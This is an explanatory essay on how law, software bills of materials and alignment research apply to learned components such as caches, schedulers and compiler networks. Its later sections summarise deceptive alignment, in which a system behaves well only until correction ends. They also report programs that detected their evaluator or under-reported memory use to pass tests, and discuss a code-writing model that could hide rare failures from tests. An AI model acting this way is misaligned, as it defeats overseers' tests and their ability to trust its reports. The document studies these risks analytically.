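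Manufacturers must draw up a *software bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. It must include at least the top-level dependencies, the other software that the product uses directly. SafeDep's *SBOM and the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)* gives the starting date as 11 December 2027 and the maximum fine as €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover. The explainer *Software bill of materials (SBOM)* notes that the list doesn't have to be public, but regulators can obtain it with a reasoned request.

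This law covers products that companies place on the market, so it does not cover software that never leaves its owner's data centres, such as Borg. The EU's main network-security law, the NIS2 Directive, applies to the operators of such software instead. It requires cloud companies, data centres and content delivery networks to manage risks to their systems and report significant incidents, whatever the cause. If a learned scheduler brought down a large cloud service, the company would have to report the outage. Less visible harms, such as wasted capacity, would probably never be reported.

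American state laws on frontier AI don't cover these components. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. LLVM's first inlining network trained for about 12 hours with 100 compilations running at once. Even if each had performed a trillion operations a second, the total would have been about 4 × 10¹⁸. The threshold is over 20 million times higher. A language model that writes a scheduling rule may well exceed it, but the developer's duties concern that model and don't extend to the rule when it is used in a scheduler.

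### Bills of materials

Bills of materials exist because companies often don't know what their software contains. When researchers disclosed a serious flaw in the logging library Log4j in December 2021, many companies had to search their systems to find out whether they used it. If somebody found a backdoor in a widely used inlining network, companies would have to search for it in the same way.

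The two main formats for software bills of materials are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Since 2023, CycloneDX has let developers list a machine-learning model as a component, with details of its design, training data and limitations. SPDX added similar fields for models and datasets in 2024. People call a list that uses these fields an AI bill of materials. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to list at least a product's top-level dependencies, but it doesn't clearly require an AI bill of materials.

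The four components would leave very different traces:

| Component | Ordinary bill of materials | AI bill of materials |
|---|---|---|
| Learned cache policy | The cache program, and perhaps a machine-learning library | The network's design and the source of its data, but not the weights in use on a given day |
| Learned query planner | The database, and perhaps a machine-learning library | The model and the queries that trained it |
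| Branch predictor | At most, the name of the processor | Nothing, unless the chipmaker chose to describe it |
| Borg rule | Nothing apart from the scheduler itself | Nothing, because no model runs |

A machine-learning library is a useful clue, but very small models, such as the one in LearnedCache, don't need one.

Chrome's bill of materials would list the libraries inside Chrome but not LLVM's inlining network, which stays in the compiler used to build Chrome. Both formats have optional sections for describing how developers built a product, and these could record the network.

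Code found by search is the easiest to lose track of. Once engineers have pasted Borg's four-term score into the scheduler, it looks like any other formula. The scheduler's code doesn't include the search program, the evaluator, the recorded workloads or the rejected candidates. The company's version history may mention them, if the engineer who added the rule described them. CycloneDX's section on how developers made a component could record all of this, but no law clearly requires anyone to fill it in. The public knows where the Borg rule came from only because Google DeepMind wanted to publicise AlphaEvolve.

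### Inventories like those of banks

Banks have kept lists of their models for years. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and another banking regulator issued guidance, SR 11-7, asking each bank to keep an inventory showing what each model was for, what data it used, who was responsible for it and when it was last validated. The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn input data into estimates.

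That definition is much broader than the Commission's. QO-Advisor's linear regression and HALP's predictions would clearly count. The Borg rule might also count, depending on whether its score estimates anything. The definition doesn't mention neural networks, so having only four terms would not exclude a rule. The inventory also covers a bank's internal software, which the Cyber Resilience Act would not cover.

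An inventory still depends on somebody recognising a model. Bank staff look for models in lending and trading, and would probably not think of the planner inside a database they had bought, let alone the predictor in the processor that runs it. The date of the last validation also means little for a model that has retrained thousands of times since. For HALP, it would make more sense to record the training method, the limits on the model and the checks that run alongside it.

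### Whether the law should reach further

There is a good case for leaving these components out of AI law. The AI Act concentrates on serious risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and caches aren't used to decide who gets a job or a benefit. Hand-written software can cause the same outages, and rules about outages and security cover both kinds equally. If using a learned component brought heavy additional legal duties, some operators would keep a worse heuristic to avoid them. Others might use a model to produce a fixed table of settings and then argue that the table wasn't AI.

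The people who see a gap can accept most of this. They argue that rules about outcomes depend on somebody noticing the outcome, and the harms most typical of a bad optimiser are hard to notice. To find out why a searched or trained rule looks as it does, an auditor also needs the workloads and evaluator used to produce it, and can't recover them from the code if nobody kept a record. Another weakness is that the provider states the system's purpose, and can truthfully describe the purpose of nearly every component here as "performance optimisation", whatever depends on it.

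These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly against treating learned components as high-risk and the second is mainly for knowing where they are. Without any change to the AI Act, an operator could keep a short entry for each component that lists the decision it makes, the data or evaluator used to develop it, the person who approved it and the fallback. This would be harder for a system that generated a new rule for every workload, but the operator could record the generator once and save each rule automatically.

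Such a list could also use a much looser definition than a law can. Mistakenly including a borderline case like the cache algorithm ARC would add one unnecessary line to an operator's list, while mistakenly classifying it as a high-risk AI system would burden the operator far more. Lawmakers therefore have reason to draw the boundary narrowly, but auditors have reason to draw it more broadly.

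## Whether alignment methods apply to these components

An auditor examining learned components might draw methods from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Its researchers worry that a system may pursue a different objective from the one its developers had in mind, or that it may behave well only while somebody is checking. They also worry that a capable system may act against its operators, for example by stopping them from switching it off.

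Small policies can have the wrong objective, as the KV-cache programs that kept every token showed. Whether the other alignment concerns apply depends on how a component makes decisions.

### Searching for a goal, or being selected by a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective stored inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did all the searching. Most trained models probably aren't optimizers either. If a model does search, its internal objective may differ from the training objective, since training evaluates only its outputs.

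Their example is a program trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and no one can tell which from its behaviour until it enters a maze with blue doors.

The network in HALP, YouTube's cache policy, computes a prediction from measurements of two pieces of video. It does this with a short series of sums, without searching for an output that best meets an objective. The four-term formula in Google's Borg scheduler is simpler still.

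The scheduler that uses that formula is harder to classify. Borg searches the available machines for one with a good score, so on a literal reading it is an optimizer with that score as its objective. The score is a proxy for Google's goal of reducing stranded capacity. If the mix of tasks changed enough, Borg could keep finding machines with excellent scores while more capacity went unused, much as the program in the maze could keep finding red things.

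But Borg would still be an optimizer if its score were hand-written, and it searches only a list of machines. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about searches whose objectives extend to the real world. They suggest writing the search by hand as a precaution, because a hidden search learned in training would then improve performance less. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called optimization notoriously difficult to define, and the paper leaves open whether an internal search is necessary or sufficient for the danger it describes.

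### Could training produce a hidden search?

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain when training might produce a network that searches. Suppose training has a total effort P to spend, and the component will meet N situations that each need a different response. Training can tune the component for every situation in advance, or it can build a component that works out a response when it runs. If the component does an amount x of searching, and building that ability costs f(x), the effort behind each decision is:

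(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

For example, suppose P = 1,000 and f(x) = 50x. With ten situations, each unit of search adds 1 to a decision but takes away 50 ÷ 10 = 5, so advance tuning is better. With 1,000 situations, each unit adds 1 but takes away only 0.05, so search is better. A component that answers one narrow question is probably closer to the case with ten situations.

Time limits also make hidden, learned search less likely. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to discourage such search and memory between decisions to encourage it. Scheduling and caching policies often have only microseconds for a decision, and policies in Vulcan's restricted language have no memory between decisions. But if training does produce a model that searches, a time penalty may favour one that optimises for a substitute that is faster to compute than the real objective.

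This paper describes a specific form of the worry that behaviour changes when nobody is checking, called *deceptive alignment*. Suppose a robot performs a task five times, and training can change it only after each of the first two attempts. Its developers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B. If it goes to B on the first attempt, training corrects it and it reaches B only once, but if it goes to A on the first two attempts, it can go to B on the remaining three.

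Deceptive alignment requires a system to have an objective that extends beyond the next training update, some model of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of correction will end. HALP doesn't appear to meet any of these conditions, because its training judges each comparison separately, its inputs describe pieces of video, and its training never stops. A fixed formula like Borg's can't meet any of them.

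A program can still behave differently under test without being deceptive in this sense. The CloudCast program that checked for its evaluator had no objective beyond what its few lines of code did, but its behaviour depended on whether the evaluator was present.

### The case for ordinary engineering

There is a good argument that learned components need no help from alignment research. A cache policy, for example, makes one kind of decision from a short list of options. It has no information about the people who oversee it, so it can't plan to deceive them. Engineers can test it on recorded workloads as often as they like and go back to the old heuristic if it does badly.

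This argument seems right for LLVM's inlining network, since even its worst choices produce correct programs, which engineers can rebuild. It is weaker for some other components.

#### Wrong objectives without intent

A component that can't deliberately deceive anyone can still have a wrong objective. The cache policies that under-reported their memory use misled their testers, although the policies contained no model of those people.

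An engineer could fairly describe this as the old problem of a badly chosen measure, to be fixed with a better evaluator. The fixes that worked, such as counting the tokens a program returns, were ordinary engineering. Alignment research is still useful here because it covers how strong optimisation exploits a flawed measure. Alignment researchers would expect the flaw to matter more as the search improves.

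#### One policy on every machine

A narrow decision can have wide effects if every machine makes it the same way. The Borg rule recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's capacity. A rule that wasted the same amount would be hard to notice, because no machine would look worse than the others.

Operators can keep a few machines on the old rule for comparison. If the new rule saves 0.7 per cent of capacity, keeping 1 per cent of machines on the old one gives up only about 0.007 per cent. The comparison would reveal a steady loss, but not necessarily a rare condition that makes every copy fail at once. Hubinger and colleagues describe a scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in which many AI systems fail together and people can't recover. The systems in that scenario are deceptive, whereas identical copies of a cache policy could fail together just because they share a fault.

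Hand-written rules also run on huge numbers of machines. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that engineers hold learned policies to a stricter standard, and compare this to how people judge driverless cars. The stricter standard is partly justified, because engineers have had much longer to find faults in the hand-written rules.

#### Policies that affect one another

Tests of one component usually keep everything else fixed. In production, a learned scheduler changes the requests that reach a learned cache, and the cache changes the response times that the scheduler measures. An operator with ten such components, each with two versions in use, would have 1,024 combinations to test.

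The LDOS team's article for ACM SIGOPS calls for policies that work well together, but its examples of poor coordination come from hand-written code, so the problem is real but not specific to learning. The team has had some success with a shared model component that processes network data for several controllers, including a congestion controller and a video controller. Sharing a model could improve coordination, but it also makes the components less narrow, and a fault in the shared model could affect all of them.

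#### A narrow policy by a capable author

A short scheduling rule can't model its overseers, but the language model that wrote it may be able to. If that model had an objective its operators didn't intend, it could write a rule that performs well in every test but badly under one rare condition. The CloudCast program was tailored to its evaluator, but it isn't evidence of such an objective.

The usual reply, that a good check doesn't depend on who wrote the code, holds up well for properties a checker can prove. Vulcan's compiler rejects forbidden features whoever used them, and an engineer can read a four-term formula without knowing where it came from. The reply holds up less well for the quality of decisions, because checking that depends on the test workloads, and it fails if the model that wrote the code also writes the tests. The LDOS team lists how to prevent learned policies from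 making catastrophic decisions as an open question. Alignment methods are most useful where these checks fall short, but they should be applied to the model that wrote the code.

#### Records of what other AI systems do

Operators who monitor an AI agent need records of its actions, and those records pass through schedulers, storage and networks. In the Sysdig test, legal scheduling choices alone caused the loss of nearly all the records. An agent could cause the same loss by accident if it started enough file scans, and anyone who read the remaining record would see nothing wrong.

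Engineers can fix this with ordinary methods too, by reserving processor time for the recorder, numbering the events so that gaps are visible, and pausing the agent when a number is missing. The scheduler that failed in that test was the Linux default, which people wrote by hand. The objection is therefore a reason for operators to find out what depends on a component before classifying it as "performance only", but it doesn't show that a scheduler needs alignment training.

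### Which methods carry over

Alignment methods differ in what they need from the system under examination:

| Method | Small trained network | Policy written as code | Language model that wrote the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing its behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copying its decisions into a decision tree | Yes | Seldom needed, since people can read the code | Unlikely to capture much |
| Staged release | Yes, if it is fixed | Yes | Yes |
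| Reading its written reasoning | No, it writes none | No | Yes, if it writes any and somebody saves it |
| Training it to refuse harmful requests | No, it has no way to refuse | No | Yes |

Behavioural tests are in one way more reliable for a small network than for a language model. A language model may detect a test and behave differently, which a small network can't do if its inputs contain no sign of the test. Bad decisions may be harder to reproduce, because engineers may not be able to recreate the exact inputs in a busy operating system, as Saxena and colleagues point out. An operator can partly solve this by storing a sample of the inputs with the decisions.

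Staged release, in which a few machines get a new version first, can control HALP's code but not its weights, which change without any release.

### Turning a network into a decision tree

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model reaches its outputs. For a small policy, one approach is to train a *decision tree*, a branching series of simple questions, to copy the policy's decisions. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents Metis, a tool that does this for networking controllers.

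Metis records what the network does in many situations and trains a tree on the results. When the tree's choices lead somewhere the network would not have gone, the network takes over and supplies more examples. Metis then gives more weight to situations where a mistake is expensive:

weight = expected result under the network's policy − expected result after the worst available choice

If the network's predicted score is 50 and the worst choice would lead to 10, the weight is 40. If the worst choice would lead to 48 instead, the weight is 2, so the first situation appears 20 times as often in the tree's training data. Finally, Metis removes branches until the tree is small enough to read.

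The trees performed almost as well as the networks. For the video controller Pensieve, the difference in average viewing quality was under 0.6 per cent. For AuTO, which schedules data flows in data centres, the difference in performance was within 2 per cent. AuTO's network took 62 milliseconds to make a decision, and many short flows had finished by then. The tree was about 27 times faster.

The method also helped repair Pensieve, which almost never chose two of its six quality levels. On a steady link where the best choice was always 2,850 kilobits a second, Pensieve chose it 0.4 per cent of the time and otherwise switched between a lower level and a higher one. Another team had already noticed this fault, and the first tree copied it. Meng and colleagues then added more examples of those two levels to the tree's training data, without retraining the network. The new tree beat the network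 by about 1 per cent on average.

### When a matching tree misleads

A tree can perform well while making different decisions from the network. Fidelity, the extent to which the two agree, is a stricter measure. For policies that choose from a fixed list of actions, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) measures fidelity as the share of test cases where the tree and the network make the same choice.

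*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a tool that selects decision trees for their fidelity to the original model. Trustee trains many trees on different samples of the data, corrects their mistakes using the original model, and keeps the tree that agrees most with the others. It then shows only the branches that cover the most cases. Across seven published uses of machine learning in networking, including Pensieve, fidelity was between 0.99 and 1.00.

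A tree can have perfect fidelity to a network that has learned the wrong thing, as happened in one of these cases. The network was trained to tell whether traffic came from a virtual private network (VPN), which hides what a connection carries. Trustee produced a tree with three questions that matched every one of the network's decisions, but the questions concerned three bytes that had nothing to do with VPNs. Those bytes differed between VPN and other traffic because the researchers who compiled the data had stored the two kinds in different formats.

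When Jacobs and colleagues changed those three bytes, the network's accuracy score stayed at 0.955, because the network could use other accidental differences. If the tree had fully described the network, the change would have ruined the network's results. The score fell to 0.398 only when the team altered the first 128 bytes. The tree correctly showed that a shortcut could solve the task, but it did not accurately describe how the network solved it.

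*How do I fool you?* (2019) proves that an explanation with perfect fidelity can be misleading. The proof constructs one example, so it doesn't show how often this happens. A decision tree used to explain a network might mislead, for instance, if the network uses a forbidden measurement and the tree reaches the same decisions from other measurements that carry the same information.

Trees are therefore better for finding faults than for certifying that none exist, as Jacobs and colleagues say. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) used Trustee to find a shortcut, collected new data without the shortcut, retrained the models, then used Trustee again and found another. After a third round the models appeared free of shortcuts, but the paper doesn't guarantee that they were.

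In January 2025, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues reported in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* that none of the nine published networking models they examined was credible, meaning both understandable to people and reliable in new conditions. They traced every problem to the training data. The nine models came from an informal survey and mostly classify traffic or detect attacks, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for schedulers or caches. Willinger and colleagues, who include Trustee's developers, also acknowledge that a decision tree can't imitate every model.

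If an operator runs the decision tree instead of the neural network, the auditor reads the same policy that makes the decisions, and it no longer matters how closely the tree matches the network. The tree still has to be small enough to read. One of Trustee's trees had 899 nodes before the team cut it down to its three main branches. But for a policy like Pensieve, a performance loss of under 0.6 per cent seems worth accepting for a policy that people can inspect.

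### Guaranteed safe AI

One proposal from alignment research does discuss computing infrastructure directly. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in safety-critical AI. They want each such system to come with a quantitative guarantee, which requires three things:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
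- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects
- a **verifier**, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

Translation validation already gives compilers something close to this. The specification is that the new code behaves like the old, the world model consists of the permitted inputs and the rules of the language, and a tool like Alive2 is the verifier. One of the proposal's examples is a language model that translates programs from C to Rust with a proof of equivalence.

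Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to check. Their proposal requires at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. REGUARD, which adapts its tests to a controller's responses, would be at about level 4. whiRL's proofs would be at about level 9, but they cover only a few steps at a time.

Schedulers are much harder because the world model would have to cover the rest of the operating system. This difficulty led Saxena and colleagues to favour monitoring. Dalrymple and colleagues answer a general version of this objection by saying that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

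By their own arithmetic, this is demanding for a component that makes rapid decisions. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is one in a million and a scheduler makes 1,000 decisions a second. After about 17 minutes, the guaranteed probability is only 37 per cent, though the true probability could be far higher.

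They suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. They also recommend monitoring it for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. This closely resembles a guardrail with a fallback. Saxena and colleagues cite the proposal among earlier work on guardrails for generative AI, and say their own framework is designed for operating systems rather than general machine-learning safety. The two approaches are more alike than this distinction implies, because both expect some failures to appear only at run time.

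The proposal's closest example to a learned scheduler is a trained model that would manage a computing centre by dividing capacity among customers. Its specification would cover business agreements, security and legal limits on computing power. The example is only an outline, without a worked-out model or proof. If a law capped the computing power available for training an AI system, a scheduler that enforced the cap would become a safety mechanism, and a wrong decision could allow a training run that the law forbids.
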